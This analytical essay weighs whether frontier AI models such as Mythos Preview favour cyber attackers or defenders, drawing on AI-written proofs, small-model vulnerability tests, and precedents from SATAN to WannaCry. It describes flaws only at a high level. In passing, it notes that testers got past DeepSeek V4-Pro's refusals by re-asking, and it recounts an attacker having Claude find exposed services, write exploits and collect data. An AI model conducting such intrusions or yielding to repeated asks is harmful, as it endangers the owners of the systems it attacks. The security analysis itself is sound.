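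Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs about software (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Украина, adds that the proofs cover 239 entry points and that a typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines. It also says that Rocq, a separate proof checker, verified them, so nobody had to read them line by line. Where a bug made a proof impossible, Claude repaired the code and proved the new version. Years of testing had missed some of these bugs, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

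Each proof establishes one property for a limited range of inputs, under particular assumptions. It does not cover larger inputs or parts of the library that the test never reaches. The programs had to be single-threaded (doing one thing at a time), and they ran in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor. Most servers use x86 processors, and a proof about the RISC-V version of a program does not carry over to the x86 version, because a compiler produces different machine code for each. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a proof covering a complete run of an x86 program under Linux, but Leip's team still aims to make the method work at scale.

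The choice of property to prove matters most. A program proven never to corrupt memory may still show private files to the wrong person, so the logic bugs described above can survive such a proof. To rule them out, someone has to write down precisely what the program should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article of November 2026, adds that even then a program may behave in unexpected ways that let hackers in, because designers cannot foresee everything that users will do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic manager who had a model write a formal version of some company code and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that this does not establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

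The verification company Galois takes the argument furthest. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that if AI makes proofs cheap enough, security may depend on showing that software has no flaws, and defenders could stop racing to patch the next one. This would remove much of the patch gap for new software. But Claude's proofs for repaired libraries apply only to the repaired versions, so a company running an older version still has the old bugs.

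### Ahead in the end, or ahead already

Some optimists claim that defenders will win in the end, while others claim that defenders are already ahead. The strongest objection to both claims is that a fix protects nobody until someone installs it. This objection weakens the second claim far more than the first.

If the claim is about the long run, the objection mainly affects how long the transition takes. Users of phones, web browsers and major internet services get most fixes with little effort, and Schneier and Raghavan expect defenders to do best there. Cars, electrical transformers and industrial equipment are much harder to update. According to New Statesman's *Anthropic are having a laugh with Mythos* (2026), company IT departments tend to update laptops but not routers, printers or factory controllers. Safer new code helps the owners of such machines only when they replace them, which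 may take many years. Until then, Schneier and Raghavan would put these machines behind a strict, regularly updated firewall, so that one device needs constant care instead of hundreds. This is a practical answer if the firewall is well run, and the objection doesn't defeat the long-run claim for most software.

The Bloomberg editorial makes the best case that defenders are already ahead. It expresses "guarded optimism" about the flood of discoveries. Many of the flaws had existed for years, so finding and fixing them makes everyone safer. Problems in PHP, the language behind most websites, had been visible since 2024, but their severity became clear only with AI. AI also makes it practical to search old code that nobody had time to check. Project Glasswing participants found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. The editorial finds little evidence that criminals using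 AI have had widespread success, and it credits defenders with "at least a temporary advantage".

Supporters of this view cite a Google report that monthly disclosures of flaws roughly doubled in the first half of 2026 and that attackers exploited only about 0.2% of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if disclosures double while attackers exploit the same number of flaws as before, the share falls by half although nobody is safer.

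The editorial's own figures do the most damage to the claim. According to a study it cites, companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025, and many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical ones. Mythos Preview has turned a published fix into an exploit in under a day. An organisation that takes 30 days to apply a fix could therefore be exposed for about four weeks to a flaw that perhaps no attacker knew about before the fix came out. When the PHP fixes appeared in October, Schneier told readers of Schneier on Security that updating was "the only way to regain security".

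Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects AI to bring back, in the near term, the kind of incident that widespread flaws used to cause. For example, in January 2003 the investment bank where Healey worked disconnected itself from the internet for a week while staff patched the flaw behind a fast-spreading worm. Defenders appear to be ahead in finding flaws, and probably in protecting products that update themselves, but the claim that they gain first fails for organisations that take weeks to install a fix. The case that attackers gain first is mostly about those organisations.

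Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic want more automatic updating, as do Bloomberg's editors. Carlini's team also wants software companies to release security fixes as soon as they are ready, in a form that needs no restart. The editors want the US government to buy only software that updates itself securely. Chauvin notes that automatic updates carry their own risk. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

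## The case that the alarm is an overreaction, as with DeepSeek

Those who expect attackers to gain first and those who expect defenders to do so agree that models such as Mythos Preview change a great deal. Sceptics doubt this, pointing out that a company announced a frightening product and several weeks of headlines followed, but little visible damage. The panic over DeepSeek in January 2025 looks like a precedent, since the shares that investors sold soon recovered. But some of what people believed that month turned out to be true, so the comparison needs care.

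### The panic of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Anyone could download it, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's models. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported DeepSeek's claim that training had cost $6 million, while American companies were putting billions into data centres.

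Investors had valued the chipmaker Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would need more and more chips. If R1 had cost so little, AI companies might buy fewer. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, the largest one-day loss of market value for any company up to then. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* puts the loss at $593 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* puts it at $589 billion. The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 3.1% the same day.

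Jefferies, an investment bank, called the reaction "largely overdone" the same day. An analyst at Baird pointed out that DeepSeek had built on other companies' published models, so its costs were not comparable to those of a model built from scratch. Analysts at Mizuho and Raymond James argued that cheaper AI would attract more users and so increase demand for computing power.

Investors came to share their view. According to Sherwood News, the Nasdaq 100 recovered its losses within days, and a year later Nvidia's shares were up 60%. In *Nvidia rally shows DeepSeek fears unfounded a year later*, Reinicke (2026) called the idea that AI had become much easier and cheaper to develop "largely a mirage".

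R1 also caused fears about hacking, though these got less attention than the share prices. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes concern among policymakers and cites a test by MITRE, an American research organisation, in which R1 scored over 90% on questions about offensive hacking. But answering questions about hacking is much easier than doing it. The Chinese state hackers who automated most of an operation that year also used Claude, an American model, rather than R1.

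The belief that capable models would become cheap and widely available held up much better than the bet against Nvidia. OpenAI released its own open-weight model, and in January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, credited DeepSeek with "activating" a worldwide shift towards open models (South China Morning Post, 2026). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

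Investors therefore misjudged how cheap AI would affect Nvidia, but they were roughly right that it was coming, and only its arrival matters to hackers.

### What the sceptics of 2026 say

No prominent sceptic seems to have developed the DeepSeek comparison for hacking. The nearest thing is *AI and Cyber*, a commentary that RUSI, a British defence think tank, published soon after R1's release. It warned that fears about AI and cyber security were in danger of "growing out of control", and that exaggeration had led to misguided policy before. The sceptics of 2026 mostly use other precedents.

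Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, cites GPT-2 as a precedent. OpenAI announced the model, which could write passable English, in February 2019 but held back the full version until that November because people might misuse it, for example to mass-produce disinformation. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert writes that the alarm over open models in 2019, and again when GPT-4 came out in 2023, "came and went". In his account, the models didn't remove the bottlenecks that limited disinformation. Text was already easy to produce, and the difficulty was getting people to read and believe it.

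The parallel with hacking then depends on what attackers are short of. If they lack time to write exploits, as Chauvin argues, AI supplies what they need. If they have more exploits than they can use, as Allodi and colleagues' work suggests for many of them, the GPT-2 parallel is a good one. Lambert accepts the parallel only in part. He finds the danger from hacking "far more tangible" than earlier fears about open models. In April he could not judge how much special expertise went into training Mythos Preview, or how much of the world's software could be cleaned up by defenders before others caught up. He also thinks such a large model would be too expensive for most people to run.

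Six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Reuters found the early fears overstated (*Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*, 2026). Governments had met banks to assess the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. But Reuters reported that people who worked in cyber security had reacted more calmly, and some called the broader response overblown. Lewis, in *The Myths of Mythos*, calls it sloppy to equate AI with nuclear weapons, and hopes the disruption will push people into security measures they should have taken ten years ago.

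A day after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising AI companies, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had given the model an easier job than real attackers face by switching off the browser's sandbox. He added that open-weight models could do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, although he still took the demonstration as proof that regulators had work to do.

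The sandbox objection is correct about that test. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* adds a second limit, which is that the test ran 250 trials on only 50 flaws, and every trial began from a crash that someone had already found. But Carlini and colleagues described a separate exploit that chained four browser flaws and escaped the sandbox, so the model could do more than that test showed.

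Sceptics' most cited result from real software concerns curl, a program that many other products use to transfer data. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, expected Mythos Preview to find a long list of flaws, but it found only one, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Stenberg called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) finds this evidence real but not decisive, because every major AI tool had already scanned curl, its programmers have rewritten each line more than four times on average, and it does much less than a browser or an operating system. By contrast, Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 security flaws that the Firefox team fixed in April 2026.

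### Whether small models can do the same

Marcus's point about open-weight models rests on tests by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. Its founder, Fort, ran the tests on flaws that Anthropic had advertised. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the FreeBSD function that contained the 17-year-old overflow, explained where the function's data came from, and asked eight inexpensive models to look for security problems. Each got a single question and no tools, and all eight found the overflow. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge).

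The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. Computers on the internet number the data they exchange, and OpenBSD compares two of these numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result is negative. If the numbers are about 2³¹ apart, the subtraction overflows and the result has the wrong sign. An attacker can therefore choose a number that passes two checks that no number should pass together. The code then deletes every entry in a list and tries to write to an entry that no longer exists, which crashes the machine. One of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain, and another worked out part of it. A third, Qwen3 32B, had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well but called this code "robust". Fort takes such reversals as evidence that skill at security work does not rise smoothly with a model's size.

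Finding a flaw is useful only if the model also recognises safe code. After a reader raised this, Fort gave the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120b judged it safe every time. DeepSeek's R1 and two other models reported a flaw in all three runs. A model that answers "vulnerable" to both versions has not told them apart, so the eight out of eight result means less than it seems to. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files, and a tool that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would give the kernel's programmers about 350 false reports to check.

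The tests also left out the search for the flaws. Fort told the models where to look, and his OpenBSD question hinted at the overflow. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file without hints and ran each model eight times on each flaw. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that no run described either flaw fully correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 usually reached the right FreeBSD function, but only after naming something else. When given only that function, all three leading American models recognised the FreeBSD flaw.

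However, eight failures do not prove much about a cheap model, since Anthropic itself paid for about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Semgrep similarly argues that a model that needs ten attempts at a tenth of the cost is still a reasonable buy.

AISLE then tested whether cheap models could do the searching too. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner in which OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, reads each file separately, notes where outside data enters, looks for memory errors, and reviews the suspected errors several times. Six models found the known FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the file containing it, and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired version. The extra rounds of review removed most of the false alarms.

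Fort's team then ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel, 7.5 million lines, for ten hours. Hundreds of suspected bugs survived the automatic review. The team checked the 30 to 40 highest-ranked by hand, with help from coding assistants, and found several real bugs that nobody had reported. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same network file-sharing code, and the project's security team began investigating a 26-year-old memory error. Model use for the whole weekend, including two operating systems and the comparisons, cost less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time.

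These results are better evidence than the first test because the scanner had no hint about where the new bugs were, but they cover only one kind of mistake in one family of programming languages. Fort reports that the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had discovered with its full system, and does not report finding the hard OpenBSD flaw with it. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent tester, clearbluejar, ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models, and both at first seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE has a commercial interest in the claim that the surrounding system matters more than the model. The penetration tester notes that Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's work when calling Mythos "marketing hype", advises the company.

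Companies with no stake in AISLE have found something similar. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports reproducing or making progress on several of the findings with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which are large but publicly available. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that an open-weight model, at $4.29 a run, beat Mythos on one narrow class of flaw, in which a website lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. Semgrep cautions that it graded Mythos by a different method and that Mythos was looking for many kinds of flaw at once.

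None of these tests required a working exploit. Fort asked the models how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw, and they described plausible approaches. He then added the obstacle Mythos Preview had faced, which was that the attack program took more than 1,000 bytes and the overflow had room for only 304. None of the small models thought of Mythos Preview's solution, which was to send the program in pieces over 15 requests. Some proposed other routes, but nobody ran them. Fort accepts that exploit writing may depend on the strongest models, but considers it less important for defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws. For attackers, though, writing exploits is more important than finding flaws.

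The small-model tests suggest that Anthropic's model was less exceptional at finding flaws than the announcement implied, so withholding it protected less than people hoped. But they weaken the claim that the ability is harmless, because if a $100 scan finds real bugs in an operating system, criminals can run it too. Vidoc's researchers draw the same conclusion and advise defenders to prepare for capabilities that are already public. Uren (2026) agrees in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, and thinks Western cyber agencies no longer believe that anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

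Sceptics can reasonably reply that AISLE's system had been finding serious flaws since mid-2025, using a range of models, and that criminals could have built something similar. If no surge of attacks followed, finding flaws was probably not what held attackers back. The important ability would then be writing exploits, which the small-model tests did not measure.

### Epoch AI's review

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, which contradicts Marcus's view that the step was ordinary. Its review also explains why reasonable people had seen no jump. Some outsiders had tested an early version of the model, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also both scored near the maximum on several older tests, but newer, harder tests showed a difference between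 them.

No test of finding flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked instead at 21 organisations' disclosures of serious flaws. These disclosures exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and its partners might have found many of the same flaws had they spent that sum on an older model, though nobody ran that comparison. The curl result fits this explanation, since other AI tools had already been through the code and left Mythos Preview little to find.

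Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. This claim is less dramatic than Anthropic's, but it matters in practice because people have to check each report, and false alarms were the main weakness of the small models. Overall, Epoch AI judged that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'". It expected that if everyone had them, owners would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

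Marcus and Stenberg thus have a point about discovery, at least in well-tested code, but the evidence on exploit writing goes against them. The case that the alarm was an overreaction therefore has to rest on the claim that better exploit writing will not lead to many more victims, rather than on the claim that the model was ordinary.

### How far the DeepSeek comparison goes

In January 2025 people feared that cheap AI would reduce demand for chips. The fear proved wrong because lower prices led people to use more AI, as analysts at Mizuho and Raymond James had predicted. By the same reasoning, attackers will probably use more exploits if exploits become cheaper. The comparison is therefore a reason for concern about everyone with unpatched software, unless attackers already have all the exploits they can use.

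The two alarms also had different timescales. Investors could check their fear against Nvidia's sales within months. In March 2026, before Anthropic's announcement, three security veterans, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, described a "perfect storm" for attackers over the next two years, which run to March 2028 (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* (Newport) quotes the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman as an example of alarm. Friedman predicted that every criminal and terrorist group would be able to hack major infrastructure if such a tool became widely available, but he gave no date. When Reuters reported in May that the fears looked overstated, Anthropic had given the model to only a limited group of organisations, so a quiet month was little evidence about his prediction.

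Sceptics cite GPT-5.5, which is a better test. OpenAI released it to the public and no catastrophe followed. This is evidence against the view that any strong model would bring disaster, but weaker evidence against worries about Mythos Preview in particular, because GPT-5.5 was much worse at writing exploits.

It is also harder to agree on whether the feared harm has failed to happen, because hacking has no single measure like Nvidia's share price. If the fear was that criminals would shut down power grids at will, the record supports the sceptics. Even during what security workers called "Black October" in 2026, hackers had not brought down a "cornerstone institution", according to Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe*. If the fear was that many more ordinary organisations would suffer break-ins, the absence of such a disaster doesn't show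 whether that happened. People on both sides can switch between these two fears. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, accuses alarmed commentators of doing so that October by conflating different kinds of incident and making vague claims. A sceptic who demands a collapsed power grid before admitting any harm makes the opposite mistake. Even a quiet outcome would be ambiguous, because successful repairs can make warnings look foolish, as many people thought the warnings about the year-2000 computer bug were.

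The comparison is weakest on whether the harm can be undone. Shares that fall can rise again, and an investor who held on to Nvidia lost nothing. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, which is why AISI calls the release of a highly capable one a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Stolen medical records stay stolen too. This affects how sure people should be before they act. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a harm *L* that has probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking if

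*p* × *L* > *C*

A precaution that costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent is worth taking when the probability of that harm is above 10%. An alarm could then be wrong four times out of five and still justify the expense. Most patching easily meets this standard, since it also protects against ordinary hackers.

The risk of irreversible harm is a much stronger argument for faster patching than for a ban on AI models, because some of the harm from restrictions may also be permanent. Lambert argues that a country that banned open models would probably lose its influence over the technology permanently, while other countries kept building them. Fort worries that the story of one uniquely dangerous model discourages organisations from adopting tools they could use today.

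### Baseless or early

The facts of spring 2026 fit two readings. One is that the panic was baseless, because AI makes only some steps of an attack easier, attackers face other limits, and ordinary security measures will contain the rest. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) presents a mild form of this view, reporting experts who accept that the risks are real but think established security practices and policy can largely control them. The other is that the panic was early, because the ability is as dangerous as people said and the damage will come once criminals get cheap models with the same skills.

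People who worried that DeepSeek's R1 would help hackers were right about the trend, though they had the wrong model and were too early. In January 2025 cheap open models were not much use for breaking into computers. By June 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 had hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

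Some criminals may not need a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes an attacker who gave Claude vague, unskilled instructions and let it find exposed services, write the exploit code and collect the data. The models involved, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were no longer among the strongest, and according to the newsletter, a model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same.

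A calm summer in 2026 could not have shown whether the alarm was an overreaction, because the best open-weight models that AISI tested in July only matched models from before Mythos Preview. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump in ability. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured also held for that jump, open-weight models with skill similar to Mythos Preview's would appear between August and November.

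By then some people had changed sides. Marcus, who had written in April that there was no need to panic yet, published a post in October headed "Breaking news" about AI agents and American banks, which Lawson criticised. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, who compared the moment to 1 March 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading but most countries had not yet shut down. That comparison fits the view that the alarm is early, as the DeepSeek comparison fits the view that it is baseless, but it is no stronger as evidence. The view that the alarm is early also needs a deadline, because otherwise its supporters could respond to every quiet year by asking for another. If open-weight models that write exploits as well as Mythos Preview circulate until March 2028, and the number of victims does not rise much even among organisations that patch slowly, the sceptics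 will have been right.

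## What happened after earlier hacking tools and alarms

The fears about DeepSeek and GPT-2 mostly concerned share prices and disinformation, so older episodes are closer precedents for AI that breaks into computers. Fuzzers and public attack programs gave strangers an easy way to look for weaknesses, much as AI does now. In 2017 attackers used a stolen American exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. In the late 1990s governments and companies paid for an enormous effort to fix the Y2K bug in the world's software, and the disaster they feared did not happen. Enough time has passed since all of these episodes to compare the fears with the outcomes.

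### Fuzzing

A fuzzer can test a program without understanding it, so people worried that it would suit attackers. AFL, which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released for free in 2013, made fuzzing far more efficient. It starts from an ordinary input, such as a small image file, changes a few bytes, and runs the program while recording which branches of the code the program takes. If a changed file reaches a branch that no earlier file did, AFL keeps that file and changes it further. After millions of rounds, it has often reached code deep in the program, and any crash along the way may reveal a flaw.

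Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, according to Carlini and colleagues, but they give no figure, and nobody seems to have counted the attacks that began with a fuzzer. There is much more data on defenders' use of fuzzers. Google announced its OSS-Fuzz service in December 2016, and within five months the service had found more than 1,000 bugs, a quarter of them potential vulnerabilities, according to Threatpost's *Google’s OSS-Fuzz Finds 1,000 Open Source Bugs*. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* reports that by May 2025 the service had helped programmers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

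Fuzzing's speed mattered as much as the number of bugs it found. Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz often caught mistakes within hours after they entered a project's main code. A fix made that early usually leaves no patch gap. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and also found that the service often detected bugs quickly and that developers often patched them quickly. The forecast by Anthropic's researchers depends on catching mistakes before release, so fuzzing is its best precedent.

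However, fuzzing left many flaws in some of the software it covered. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub, the code-hosting company, found 29 new flaws in GStreamer, which handles video and sound on many Linux desktops. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years. Someone has to write a fuzzer for each part of the code. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139. Some projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz get no testing because they fail to build, though their developers may assume that Google is protecting them.

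Fuzzing can also miss code that a program takes from another project. Ubuntu's standard document viewer came with a library for DjVu, an old format for scanned pages, but the viewer's OSS-Fuzz set-up left that library out. The same researcher found a critical flaw in the library, and a colleague turned it into an attack that only required the victim to open a file.

Even a fuzzer that reaches every line can miss a flaw. GitHub gives the example of a web server that calculates

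size = content length ÷ (4,312 − padding)

where the sender of a request chooses the padding. A fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times and found nothing, because it never tried a padding of exactly 4,312, which makes the server divide by zero and crash. Anyone who reads the line can see the problem. Other flaws appear only with inputs of several gigabytes, or after seconds of running, and fuzzers normally give each input a few milliseconds.

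Chauvin points out that OSS-Fuzz publishes reports on which code its fuzzers reach, so an attacker can search the rest for flaws. Defenders' fuzzing therefore removes flaws that an attacker's fuzzer would also have found, but attackers can still find others by different methods.

AI has begun to fill some of these gaps. Google started using language models to write new fuzzing programs in August 2023. By November 2024 these programs had extended testing to 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects, and one had found a flaw in OpenSSL that was probably two decades old. Google said the existing human-written programs could not have found it (The Hacker News, 2024). In 2026 the bug-hunting project FuzzingBrain reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them after checking existing OSS-Fuzz set-ups for mistakes. The team found a 25-year-old error in OpenSSL when it repaired a broken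 set-up.

This history supports the view that defenders will win in the long run. It is a poor guide to the transition, though, because fuzzers only find crashes. Experts still had to turn those crashes into exploits, so how much attackers gained from fuzzing depended on how many experts they had. AI can now do that work too. But defenders are better off in one respect, because they got access sooner. OSS-Fuzz launched three years after AFL was released, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders on the day it announced the model.

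### Public attack tools: SATAN and Metasploit

In 1995, SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks) caused an alarm that closely resembled the one in 2026. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote it to check networks for known weaknesses. The user entered the name of a machine or a whole network, chose a light, normal or heavy scan, and clicked to start. SATAN then contacted each machine, identified its services, and listed its weaknesses with instructions for fixing them. For example, it could find that a machine let anyone on the internet log in without a password, which was the default setting on many manufacturers' machines.

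Because SATAN was free and easy to use, some people expected chaos. The Oakland Tribune compared its release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5000 addresses" (quoted in O'Reilly's *Protecting Networks with SATAN*, 1998). Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, reported that Farmer had lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the plan to release it and that a prominent internet figure wanted him shot. Brown also noted that every flaw SATAN looked for was already public. SATAN saved people the difficult work of collecting that information.

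The two programmers gave defenders a head start. According to the schedule in Sun Managers' *Satan-where to find it*, selected experts received the program on 24 February, selected major sites on 15 March, and everyone else on 5 April. A week before the public release, the US Energy Department's computer security team wrote in *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995) that the safety of any system depended on "who utilizes SATAN first". The team added that administrators could easily fix most of the weaknesses, though some had no satisfactory solution yet. It also released a free program that warned administrators when someone scanned their systems with SATAN.

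The best record of what followed comes from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helped sites that reported attacks. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, reconstructed 4,299 incidents from the center's files. SATAN appears in 21 of them, the last in October 1995. Reported incidents grew by 41% to 62% a year until 1994, then fell slightly in 1995. Relative to the size of the internet, the number of sites involved in incidents each day had been declining since 1990.

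A moderate effect might not show up in these files, because CERT's staff noted which tool an attacker had used in only 18% of incidents and many attacks were never reported to them. Howard's *Security Incidents on the Internet* (1998) cites two US military studies, one estimating that victims reported one attack in eight and the other one in 140, though Howard argues that few severe incidents went unreported. The number of sites suffering break-ins each day jumped in June 1995, two months after SATAN came out. In July, CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995) described a large increase in attacks on NFS, the file-sharing system in which Mythos Preview later found its FreeBSD flaw, and said that programs to automate such attacks had become widespread. SATAN checked for weak NFS settings, but the summary does not mention it, and CERT had published a warning about NFS the year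 before. SATAN may have contributed to the rise in attacks that summer, but nothing in the record is as severe as the comparison to rifles in 5,000 homes suggested.

The quiet after SATAN's release was not due to repairs. Some 20 months later, in November and December 1996, Farmer used SATAN and other simple checks on about 2,200 systems, mostly prominent websites belonging to banks, newspapers and government bodies, without breaking into any of them. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reported that nearly two-thirds of the prominent systems had serious potential vulnerabilities, about twice the rate among systems picked at random. *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) reported that nearly one-third were highly vulnerable.

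Few owners seem to have been watching either. Farmer's scans left traces in the systems' logs and could easily have been mistaken for an attack, yet he received only three e-mails in response, according to *Testing methodology*, an account of how he did the survey. In his speech *On Computer Espionage*, Farmer says he also wrote to the manager of the White House website about a security problem there and never got a reply.

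SATAN therefore supports the sceptics more convincingly than DeepSeek does, because it was an actual hacking tool and most of its potential victims were exposed. But there was less to steal in 1995. Garfinkel pointed out that none of the vulnerable websites held truly sensitive information such as bank statements. SATAN also found only known weaknesses, left the user to exploit them, and ran only on Unix, which few people outside universities and large companies had. An AI model works on anyone's computer or through a website, and ransomware now makes it profitable to break into places that would not have interested a hacker in 1995.

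Metasploit, a free tool released in 2003, went further by supplying ready-made exploits that a user can launch with a single command. Security staff use it to check whether an attack would work on their own systems, but attackers can use the same command on other people's.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, looked for Metasploit's effect in four years of data from about 50 groups of honeypots in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's exploits against one of their own honeypots and recorded the traffic each produced, which gave them about 4,000 signatures. They then searched the honeypot data for matching traffic and kept the matches whose timing fitted the exploit's release. About 700 groups of similar attacks passed the strictest filter.

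The attacks peaked one day after Metasploit released an exploit and had mostly stopped a day or two later. Some began before the release. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected the attackers to be amateurs, with use of each exploit growing by word of mouth and fading over weeks. They concluded instead that organised groups, probably controlling many hijacked computers, watched for new exploits and tried each one across the internet at once.

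The study's method produces part of this pattern, because its strictest filter discarded any group of attacks whose busiest day fell more than five days from a release. A looser filter without that condition showed a similar burst, but it still required the first attack to come within two days of a release. The honeypots also recorded few attacks overall. They were simple imitations that only a broad scan would hit, so they could not detect someone using Metasploit against one chosen company.

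The finding on speed supports those who expect attackers to gain first. Even in the mid-2000s, some attackers needed only a day to start using a public exploit, and few owners could have installed a fix by then. Metasploit also let security staff prove to their managers that a flaw was dangerous, but nobody seems to have measured how many fixes were installed sooner as a result. AI differs mainly in the supply of exploits. The Metasploit versions that Ramirez-Silva and Dacier studied contained roughly 130, each of which a skilled person had written and chosen to publish, whereas a model can write one for whichever flaw its user names.

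### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The 2017 attacks are the clearest case in which patching came first and still failed. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and it gave an attacker control of a machine without any action by the user. Most specialists believe the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it, and the agency reportedly used it for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. The NSA reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw after the theft.

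| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes a fix for the versions of Windows it supports | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It was also a worm, so each infected computer searched for others with the same flaw and infected them. Estimates range from 200,000 to more than 300,000 infected computers in about 150 countries. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers it could see ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and for which a fix had been available for 59 days. Many people had at first blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported and for which it had published no free fix.

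In England's National Health Service, alerts about an available fix did not get every organisation to install it. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent alerts in March and April telling local organisations to patch, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. The organisations that WannaCry infected had all been running unpatched or unsupported Windows. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other trusts in England, and estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, most of it spent on restoring systems and data.

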